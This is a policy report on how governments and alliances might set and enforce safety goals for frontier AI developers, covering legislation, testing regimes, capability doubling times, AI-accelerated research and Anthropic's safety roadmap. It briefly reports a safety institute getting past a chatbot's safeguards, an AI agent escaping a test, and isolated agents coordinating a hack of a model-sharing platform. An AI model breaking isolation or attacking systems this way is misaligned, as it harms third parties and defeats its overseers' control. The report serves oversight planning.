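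Earlier pledges have a mixed record. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). That is a fair result for a promise nobody could enforce, but publishing a policy takes little effort.

Companies did worse on promises that cost more to keep. When researchers scored 16 companies on commitments made to the White House from 2023 onward, the average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, so some may have had better security than their scores suggest. Even so, outsiders have little reason to trust a pledge they cannot check, and the White House had not told the companies what evidence to publish.

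Speed is the main argument for pledges. The Joint Commitment went from signatures to deadlines in nine weeks, and no legislature is likely to match that. A government can therefore use a pledge to start work on goals that developers don't much mind, provided it asks at the outset for a date and published evidence.

### Technical best practice

On 12 October Britain's AI Security Institute announced that it would work with developers on technical practices for building frontier AI safely. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that models' abilities have outpaced several ways of managing their risks, and that dangers now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. The institute says that it is not trying to impose requirements, but that the practices could later inform formal standards.

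Officials need developers' knowledge to write sensible goals. For example, a rule that every company must be able to stop a misbehaving model within ten minutes could be trivial to meet on one computer system and impossible on another. Engineers who run these systems can say which measure makes sense, and they are more likely to adopt a practice they helped design.

The British institute has made this kind of cooperation work without the threat of fines. In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that one of the institute's teams had got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The team passes its findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that other national institutes and independent evaluators also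 use Inspect, the institute's free testing software, and suggests that it could become the industry standard.

Cooperation fails when a company and the institute disagree. The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary arrangements do not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute thinks a model is more dangerous than its developer does. An institute that relies on goodwill may also hesitate to publish an embarrassing result, since the company could refuse to share its next model.

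The American government's request in September showed that goodwill offers little protection. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the loss of access lasted 17 days. After it ended, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, admitted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

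Best practice therefore helps in writing goals but does little to make reluctant companies meet them. The European Union has combined it with law. Its AI Act sets broad duties for companies that develop the most powerful models, and a code of practice, which experts drafted in consultation with developers, describes how to comply. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the legal duties still apply to the company.

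### Contracts and support

A government can also give developers something they want in return for accepting goals. Zelikow and colleagues expect their proposed defence coalition to rely on the best private expertise in the world, so they call for a "historic public-private partnership" with at least ten major issues to negotiate. Developers would have considerable bargaining power, because the government would need them for the work meant to protect the public from AI.

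Governments can offer developers help in return for accepting a capability goal. An intelligence agency can warn a developer that a foreign state is trying to steal its model weights, and help it check staff for links to that state. Officials can speed up permits for power lines and data centres. A contract for this help could, for example, require the developer to show by the end of 2028 that it can keep a team of government-hired attackers out of its weight storage for 30 days. A court can enforce a contract, and a developer might accept a tough condition for help it can't buy elsewhere.

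But the government offering the contract may object to safeguards that limit what its forces can do. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic because the company would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the US president make companies put government orders ahead of other customers, pay them to expand production, and demand information about what they can do. President Biden used the information power in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report large training runs and the results of safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) mentions the act as a possible way to make developers hand over models for review.

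A president could act quickly under this law, without waiting for Congress. But Congress wrote it mainly to get companies to produce more, and it is unclear whether a president could use it to make them hold something back. The next president can also reverse those orders, as Trump did, so the law is poorly suited to goals that take several years to meet. If a president can use the law to force a developer to add safeguards, a president could also use it to force the developer to remove them. The Cato Institute cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a warning about wide executive discretion.

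### Legal duties

The US government's main arrangement for testing models before release is formally voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a secret process for measuring models' hacking skills. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the agencies would also decide how skilled a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers would give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before release. Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* points out that the order expressly creates no licence or permit for AI models.

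In practice, a developer may not feel free to refuse. De Mooy writes that the companies probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. The June export controls had just kept Anthropic's newest models offline for 19 days, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a restricted group for two weeks. About 100 organisations had access to restricted models, and the government had not published how it chose those organisations.

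De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, but thinks that outsiders should be able to answer five questions about it:

- Which abilities bring a model under review?
- How long can the review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
- Who gets early access, and why?
- How can a developer appeal?
- What will the public learn, and when?

The White House planned to keep the framework secret, so outsiders could not respond. De Mooy proposes that a model go on sale by default when the review period ends, unless officials name a legal power for holding it back and explain their reasons. This rule would stop a 30-day review from quietly becoming a 90-day one. It would also pressure an understaffed agency to clear a model it had not finished testing, so planners who adopt it must also fund enough testers.

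A developer cannot plan to meet a threshold that it is not allowed to know. Semafor partly defends the secrecy, arguing that the public is not missing much because the science is too immature for anyone to certify a model as safe. It says the real purpose is to give the government a head start on new hacking skills, which the government would want to keep private. That is a good reason to hide test questions and results that would help an attacker, but not to hide the threshold. De Mooy notes that for decades the United States published the encryption strengths and computer speeds that triggered its export controls while keeping its assessment methods secret.

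American states and the European Union already impose some binding duties. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York has passed a similar law. The duty to follow a published framework is especially useful for a capability plan because it can make a company's own goal binding. But California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a thousand times too small to stop developer X from cheating in the example above. A company can also avoid the risk of a fine by writing a vaguer framework.

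The EU's AI Act has stronger penalties. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. For a company with $40 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, enough to deter X if regulators caught half of all breaches. The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, so it is not yet clear how it will use them.

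Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
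| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside companies, developers are liable for unintended harm that their models do to third parties, and the government can limit how fast models' abilities grow |

The MONITOR Act would do most to solve the problem of the two developers, because neither could sell a model before approval. It would also make one regulator's delays very expensive. The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months, and by then developers would probably have replaced their current models several times. None of the three would override stronger state laws. According to Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft from earlier in the year would have temporarily suspended some of those laws.

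Two countries without a leading developer are also considering legislation. Australia announced in November that frontier developers operating there would have to allow independent evaluation, maintain security and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The government gave no start date and has not said which models the rules would cover (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). The British committee wants its government to close ten gaps, including the lack of legal power to obtain models, require incident reports and stop a dangerous release.

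A small country's power over a developer depends on what the developer would lose by leaving. Australia can threaten to close a market that companies would like to keep, but they can withdraw if compliance costs more than their Australian sales are worth. If several countries adopted the same duty, they would be harder to abandon, and a developer could satisfy all of them with one set of tests. Allies therefore have good reason to agree on the wording of a goal, even if each enforces it separately.

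### Competition law and secrets between rivals

Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell. A joint promise to delay dangerous models could look like such an agreement, even if the companies made it to protect the public.

The legal risk of coordinating is already a practical problem. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, also reported that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption for safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said safety work need not wait for one. The case may be hard to prove, because leaders who separately say they favour a slowdown have not necessarily agreed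 to anything, but it could still make company lawyers more cautious about what staff discuss.

Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for most of a capability plan, such as shared work on test methods, whereas an exemption could also protect developers' discussions of prices and release dates. The Joint Commitment makes guidance more urgent because the six companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

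If a law requires every developer to wait 30 days, they can all delay without making an agreement with rivals that might lead to antitrust claims. The Defense Production Act can also protect companies from such claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government supervises. FEMA used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government could also use it for AI incident response, where developers may have to share information within hours.

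Even when the law allows companies to discuss near misses, they have good reasons not to. Describing one may reveal how a developer's next model works, embarrass the developer before investors or give a plaintiff evidence. A government body can receive such reports in confidence and pass on only what other developers need, such as the method an AI agent used to escape from a test. Piper Alderman notes that the Australian announcement did not limit how authorities could use the information in an incident report. Without such a limit, companies will be tempted to report as little as the law allows. The limit should not protect a company from punishment for the incident itself, or companies could escape responsibility by reporting first.

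### Finding people to check the work

All four approaches need public officials who can tell a good safety test from a bad one, and developers can pay such people far more. Britain's institute has recruited well despite offering lower salaries, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. It had about 100 employees in May 2026 and £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding. Its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million for the year. The British figure is not for a single year, but the difference is still very large.

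The US government has the strongest legal power over frontier developers but only a small civilian institute to advise it on using that power. Britain has a larger institute but less legal power. Each could benefit from the other's strengths, but only if American officials let British testers examine the models.

Governments could borrow staff from developers, though people who expect to return to a company may hesitate to criticise it. They could also rely on private auditors, as the Joint Commitment does. The Cato Institute likes that companies can choose their auditor and that the auditor needs no government licence, because licensing could be slow and rigid. But an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that in Britain the AI Security Institute could help set requirements for firms that check models used in critical infrastructure,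 and the national accreditation service could certify the firms that meet them. A relatively small public staff could then concentrate on overseeing those firms.

Money alone would not produce enough qualified people quickly. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told guests at the launch of the Dumfries principles that safety and security research needed "an order of magnitude more resources and talent", according to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). If a plan gives developers 20 new legal duties but the regulator has no staff to check compliance, those duties will in practice be voluntary pledges.

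### Developers who stay outside

Some developers will ignore the plan, and a few of them publish their model weights, which they cannot later take back. The British committee worries particularly about Chinese models, which are cheap, spreading quickly, and made by companies beyond the reach of British law.

The AI Security Institute found that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the current gap holds, American developers' safeguards on a dangerous hacking skill will give defenders roughly half a year before a model with a similar skill is free to download.

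This weakens the case for strict duties on the developers inside the plan, since they bear the burden and criminals may only need to wait for an outside model to catch up. But half a year is long enough to repair many of the weaknesses a new model can find. The duties also matter for the most capable current models, which no outsider has matched yet, and for accidents inside a developer's own systems, which don't depend on anyone else's weights.

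No pledge or domestic law will bind a foreign developer that sells nothing in the countries concerned. Governments can still test its models as soon as the weights are released, warn hospitals and power grid operators, and require cloud companies in their own territory to respond when a customer uses one of the models for an attack. The plan should assign these tasks to public bodies, because no developer has a duty or much reason to do them. The American review of hacking risks would cover only the top American models and exempt cheaper ones, according to a Politico report cited by Semafor, so it would miss much of this problem.

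### Whether the rules protect large companies

Critics also suspect that large developers want regulation because smaller rivals cannot afford it. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is plausible. If audits, reports and security tests cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in sales would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on them, while one with $200 million would spend 10 percent.

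Supporters usually reply that the duties apply only to the largest developers. California's strictest requirements cover companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. They don't apply to a start-up that adapts an existing model for dentists. Legislators can also scale the duties to the model's danger, so that a company pays for weapons tests only if its model could plausibly help with weapons.

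If duties apply only above a computing threshold, a small company could have a dangerous model and no duties. De Mooy points out that a company can keep a training run just below the threshold, and that cheaper methods applied after training can make a model much more dangerous without crossing it. If legislators close this gap by basing duties on tests of what models can do, some small developers will have to pay. They should, because a stolen or misused model does the same damage whatever its developer's revenue. Governments could reduce the burden by providing the tests for free.

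Informal arrangements may favour large companies even more than laws do. The Cato Institute objects that smaller and future developers had no part in writing the Joint Commitment, though courts might one day treat it as the industry standard. The unpublished list of organisations with early access to restricted models is worse in this respect, because a company left off it does not know how to get on it. Under a published law with a clear threshold, a new company at least knows when its duties will begin and has a chance to object before they do.

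## Choosing the length of the cycle and the triggers for revision

NATO sets its goals every four years. Models change so much in that time that a frontier AI plan on the same schedule could prepare for the wrong danger. More frequent reviews help only to a limited extent, because they don't speed up the construction of a laboratory that takes 18 months to build.

### How much models change in one cycle

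If a model capability doubles every d months, then over a cycle of T months it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026) gives doubling times of 7 months for software development and 5 months for cybersecurity. At those rates, a four-year cycle would contain about 6.9 doublings in software, or growth of about 116 times, and 9.6 in cybersecurity, or about 776 times.

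Some estimates of the doubling time are shorter. METR (2026), a Californian research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found a seven-month doubling time for software over the whole period from 2019 to 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts the doubling time since late 2024 at about 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Skill and estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a quarter | Growth in a year | Growth in four years |
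|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 1.3 times | 3.3 times | 116 times |
| Software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 1.6 times | 7.2 times | about 2,800 times |
| Hacking, AISI's estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 1.3 times | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| Hacking, Fist and colleagues | 5 months | 1.5 times | 5.3 times | 776 times |
| Hacking, AISI's estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 1.6 times | 5.9 times | about 1,200 times |

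AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for AI hacking capability from 8 months to 4.7 in a single winter, which raised the implied four-year growth from 64 times to about 1,200. Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by Lyptus Research also found a speed-up, with a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. Small differences in doubling time greatly change the growth implied over four years. METR's estimate for software since 2023 is 129 days, with a 95 percent interval of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The slow end of that interval implies four-year growth of about 600 times, and the fast end about 17,000 times.

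All these estimates describe the doubling of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. Testers measure a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR timed skilled people on most of the tasks and then had AI agents try the same tasks. METR fits a curve to the agents' success rates to estimate the task length at which an agent would succeed 50 or 80 percent of the time. AISI estimated, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, though the model itself may need much less time.

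A time horizon 116 times as long doesn't make a model 116 times as dangerous. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear answers, and agents do worse on messier work. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so an experienced employee would often finish sooner. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that OpenAI's and Google's records of how their staff use AI show shorter tasks and slower growth than the benchmarks suggest. This objection is serious for office work but probably weaker for hacking, where an attacker can see at once whether a break-in worked. AISI's hacking tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack needs. But AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, so its results understate what the newest models can do.

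The tests are also reaching the limit of what they can measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, is about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable, and by October its list included none of the newest frontier models. Growth by a factor of 116 from 12 hours would mean tasks that take a person about eight months, and growth by a factor of 2,800 would mean tasks that take more than 16 years. The formula shows that planners can't write detailed technical goals four years ahead and expect them to fit, though it isn't a forecast for 2030.

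### Working back from the date of need

Suppose an alliance needs a secure laboratory for testing hacking skills, and that hiring, vetting and building take 18 months. If the need appears the day after ministers adopt their goals, the alliance has to wait for the next cycle before it can start on the laboratory. The total wait could be 48 + 18 = 66 months on a four-year cycle, 30 months on a yearly one and 21 months on a quarterly one. Moving from a four-year cycle to a yearly one therefore saves three years, while moving to a quarterly one saves another nine months but requires four times as many reviews. No schedule gets the wait below 18 months, and in that time hacking skill would grow about 12 times if it doubled every five months (2^(18/5)).

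Planners therefore have to start from the danger and count backwards:

latest start = earliest plausible date of need − lead time − margin

Suppose, using invented figures, that it is 1 January 2027 and the laboratory must be open before models can reliably do hacking tasks that take an expert 160 hours, about a month of work. The best models now manage 20 hours, so reaching 160 would take three more doublings. If the fastest plausible doubling time is four months, models could reach 160 hours in 12 months, on 1 January 2028. With a lead time of 18 months and a margin of three months for delays, the alliance should have started on 1 April 2026, nine months ago. If the doubling time is seven months, models will take 21 months and the alliance has to start today.

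The rule uses the earliest plausible date because opening a laboratory a year late leaves the alliance unable to tell which models are dangerous, while opening it a year early costs a year of salaries and lets staff practise on current models. But if planners call every imaginable date plausible, everything becomes urgent and the rule no longer helps them choose. They could use the date by which experts see a one in ten chance of the need arising, and apply the rule only to safety capabilities that a government could not improvise.

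An alliance that has missed its latest start date can still shorten the lead time. It might rent a secure site, borrow staff from an ally, or take six months to open a small laboratory that can test one model at a time. It could also try to postpone the need by slowing AI development, as some have proposed.

A sensible schedule would set goals four years ahead, because constructing buildings and developing careers takes that long, and revise them every year when governments set their budgets. A small staff could check the signposts every quarter and recalculate the latest start date for each goal. Ministers would need to meet between annual revisions only if a trigger for revision had been met.

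### Fixed dates and if-then commitments

A date lets a finance ministry budget for a goal and lets a reviewer see whether a state has missed it. But the date is a guess about when the danger will arrive, and new information can make it outdated, as in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their switch to post-quantum encryption to the first half of 2027. If-then commitments avoid this guess by tying safeguards to what models can do, so a developer's duty to add a safeguard, and the cost of doing so, come later if models improve slowly and sooner if they improve quickly.

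But a promise to apply a safeguard is worthless if nobody has built it, so the lead-time problem remains. People can also disagree about whether the condition has occurred, as happened with Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research, a doubled pace of progress. According to Benzinga (2026), the company reported in August 2026 that its research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI, but that it was less sure of this than before because its tests had begun to saturate. In November METR, which had spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of model capability were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

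Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends on how the rule treats uncertainty. It hasn't if the whole interval must be above 2, and it has just missed if the best estimate decides. If a real possibility of being above 2 is enough, it crossed some time ago. The estimate also depends on which models are included, and an earlier one that left out some unreleased models was only 1.7. A plan should specify both the rule and the models before anyone sees a result. Where acting late would be very harmful, a real possibility should be enough to trigger at least the precautions that are easy to take.

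A plan also has to say who judges whether a model has passed a threshold. Under the US order on testing models before release, the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the secret threshold, and its director then decides which models have passed it. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would have government-funded research centres test models and report each one as exceeding the threshold, not exceeding it, or "undetermined". The NSA would still decide. The undetermined category is useful because a plan can specify what happens next, such as a second test within ten days.

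Dates and conditions work best together, with a date for building a safeguard and a condition for using it. For example, a developer might promise to build a sealed computer system with no route to the internet by 30 June 2028, and to run any model there that can break into a well-defended network without human help. The plan must also cover the case where such a model arrives in 2027, before the system is ready. It might require the developer to keep the model switched off except for supervised tests. Without such an instruction, the developer would have to decide what to do under commercial pressure.

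### Planning around assumptions

Researchers at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around 1990, when the Soviet threat that had shaped its plans was disappearing. The method looks for the beliefs that could bring a plan down. For a plan to test every frontier model within ten working days before its release, it would go like this:

1. **List the assumptions.** The plan assumes that developers will hand over their models, that the tests can still tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and that a model can do no harm before its release.
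2. **Pick out the ones that matter.** These are assumptions that could fail during the life of the plan and would wreck it if they did. All three qualify.
3. **Choose signposts.** For access, one might be a developer delivering a model late twice in a row.
4. **Act to keep the assumptions true.** Governments could pass a law requiring access.
5. **Prepare for them to fail.** The institute could practise testing a model within 48 hours of its public release.

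The assumption that harm comes only after release has already failed. FAS recounts that in 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A plan written around release dates would therefore need new goals for models that developers use only internally.

Adaptive pathways come largely from Dutch work on flood defences, which must be planned without knowing how fast the sea will rise. Planners first work out the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough. A sea wall might be enough until the water has risen by half a metre, whether that takes 30 years or 70. They then list what could replace the wall and check whether any early choice would rule out a later one. Houses built right behind the wall, for instance, would leave no room to widen it. Finally, planners pick a first measure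 that keeps the good options open and agree on a trigger for moving to the next.

The trigger has to come early enough to build the new measure before the old one fails. Suppose an institute's hardest hacking task takes an expert 12 hours, so its test stops being useful once models have a 12-hour time horizon. A harder test takes six months to write. If the time horizon doubles every five months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/5) = 2.3 while the staff write the test. They should start when the best model reaches 12/2.3 = 5.2 hours. A three-month margin would lower the trigger to about 3.5 hours. AISI's set of tasks also stops at 12 hours, and Claude Mythos completed the six longest on every attempt, so AISI could no longer tell how far the model's skill extended.

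Three sample signposts for a frontier AI plan might look like this.

| Signpost | Trigger | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over more of its own development | At any leading developer, AI agents complete 25 percent of code changes without human edits | Within 30 days, planners recalculate every latest start with the fastest doubling time measured in the past year |
| A danger test wears out | A model reaches the time horizon at which work on a harder test must begin | The institute starts writing the harder test and runs both on the next model |
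| A restricted skill becomes free | A model with published weights matches the level at which developers restrict access | Governments warn hospitals and power companies within 48 hours and move money from access controls to defence |

The levels are only illustrative, but the 25 percent can be compared with figures from Google DeepMind, where the share of code changes handed entirely to an agent rose from 7.5 percent in April 2026 to 11.9 percent in September. At that rate it would pass 25 percent around the end of 2027. The plan should define in advance what counts as a code change. Planners also need such figures from companies, which mostly don't have to publish them. According to Fist and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would at least require developers to report regularly and confidentially on catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

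### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

If AI is making AI research faster, past doubling times are a poor guide to future ones. In the laboratory example, halving the fastest doubling time from four months to two would bring the earliest date of need forward from 12 months to six.

METR's study of Anthropic is the strongest evidence that this is happening. METR's researchers saw scores for unreleased models, training figures and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they guessed that AI accounts for about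 80 percent of the current acceleration, but called this guess very uncertain.

AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers and does not yet replace them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR was right to give those answers little weight, because a person who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

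The public can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more dramatic.

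Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant overall acceleration in its October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, after surveying 12 senior leaders and specialists, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). AI wrote more than 75 percent of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of changes still needed human edits, and Argon solved only about half of the tasks in an internal test. The company's index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before.

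That is an increase of 30 percent, at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. It was not statistically significant, but a few months of data could easily miss a real change of that size. The two findings may therefore conflict less than the headlines suggested. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that by late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was attributing the recent leap in the company's models to AI's help in building its successors. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, though DeepMind had also released stronger models since October.

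Other evidence is mixed. Epoch AI compared four measures of progress and found that progress sped up on three of them around when reasoning models appeared. It did not speed up on the fourth, in which models get five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools. Part of the acceleration may therefore reflect training aimed at the kind of work that most tests contain. OpenAI's base models improved steeply in 2026, but the company attributes most of the improvement to long-running research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation.

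METR also tested AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record that volunteers had already cut from 45 minutes to under two. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, improved it by about 1.5 percent, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People could have done that for less than $4,000, based on METR's rough estimate of $2,500 of human work for each percent. But developers have since built much stronger models, and METR (2026) cautions that success or failure on toy problems may be weak evidence about frontier research.

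Progress at Anthropic has very probably sped up, and AI is probably a large part of the reason. It is much less clear that this acceleration will cause further acceleration. METR saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months, but changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study. Planners should assume the faster rate when scheduling the start of work with a long lead time. They should also keep goals that would matter only if progress were slow, because DeepMind's October findings could still prove the better guide.

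### Slowing development down

The alliance in the example needs 21 months to open its laboratory but may have only 12, the time models take to double in skill three times at four months per doubling. If each doubling took seven months, the alliance would have the full 21. Seven months was the average doubling time from 2019 to 2025, so progress would need to slow but not stop. A single 90-day wait, the longest in Dario Amodei's proposal for legislation, would provide three of the nine missing months.

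On 12 September 2026, during METR's study of Anthropic, Amodei first called for developers to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic had said in June that it would slow or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, Tom's Hardware reports.

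Fist and colleagues propose preparing for a slowdown without ordering one yet. The government would first define how much automation of AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A developer that passed that level would get incentives to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work or wider use of existing models. Society would lose less than under a general pause, because hospitals and businesses could keep adopting existing AI.

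OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes a more specific proposal. Developers would agree on a limit that none would cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a stated standard. The limit could be set in log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further surprising abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

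Unlike a hacking test, log-perplexity doesn't require planners to guess which dangerous skill will appear next. But developers use different data and divide text into different units, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Log-perplexity also misses improvements made after the first stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have done little to slow the arrival of reasoning models. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and suggests combining log-perplexity with other measurements.

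Critics of a slowdown worry about what governments would do with the power to impose one. Fist and colleagues are themselves unsure that a slowdown would do more good than harm, and fear that the rules could penalise cautious developers or concentrate power in a few companies. If Naam is right about how AI performs in real work, a slowdown would also delay useful products to avoid a danger that is further off than it looks. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks fully automated AI research arriving this quickly would probably end in catastrophe, and would consider stopping the developers altogether.

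Slowing only the leaders would let others catch up. The best Chinese models with published weights were only four to seven months behind on hacking, so a nine-month slowdown that excluded their developers could erase the lead. An agreement that covered only releases would be easy to get around, since METR saw the full acceleration at Anthropic only by including unreleased models. Inspectors would need regular access inside the companies. The draft SAFE AI Act would provide that access, along with a power to limit the pace.

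Any slowdown should also have a condition for ending it. If the limit lifts on a fixed date, developers can wait it out while the laboratory falls behind schedule. If it lifts only when the laboratory passes an agreed test, developers have a reason to lend the laboratory engineers. Governments would then need their own deadline for funding the laboratory, because otherwise they could prolong the limit by not funding the work.

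## Reviewing progress: what published developer plans show

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is the closest thing to a capability plan from a developer. Since February 2026, the company has used it to publish dated safety goals, a log of changes and an archive of old goals. Anthropic has done well on narrow technical goals and less well on alignment. It has graded every goal itself, and outsiders can confirm very few of the grades.

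### The goals so far

By 5 December Anthropic had closed six of the 11 goals below. It counted four as met, called one "broadly achieved" and retired the other. It has not recorded any goal as missed.

| Goal | Measure | Original date | Changes | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security research | Choose and begin one to three projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Completed by 2 April |
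| Write principles for keeping customer data | An internal report, then a new goal or a decision not to set one | 1 April 2026 | None | Completed; no new goal |
| Carry out two security projects | An inventory for an extremely secure research environment; a prototype that ties outputs to particular weights | 15 May and 30 September 2026 | Inventory moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
| Propose policies for the whole industry | A published set of "ambitious" proposals | 1 July 2026 | None | Completed |
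| Keep Claude in line with its constitution | Checks on training data and systematic tests of behaviour | 1 October 2026 | Wording changed in July | Retired 19 October |
| Automate red-teaming | Find jailbreaks at least as well as all bug bounty participants together | 1 January 2027 | None | Completed 6 October |
| Automate investigations of attacks | A system that needs little or no human help | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
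| Monitor all internal AI development | Central records of critical work, which AI searches for problems | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Improve security throughout the company | "A strong majority" of a list of improvements | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added in October | Open |
| Propose rules for embedded evaluators | A published proposal | 15 December 2026 | Set in October | Open |
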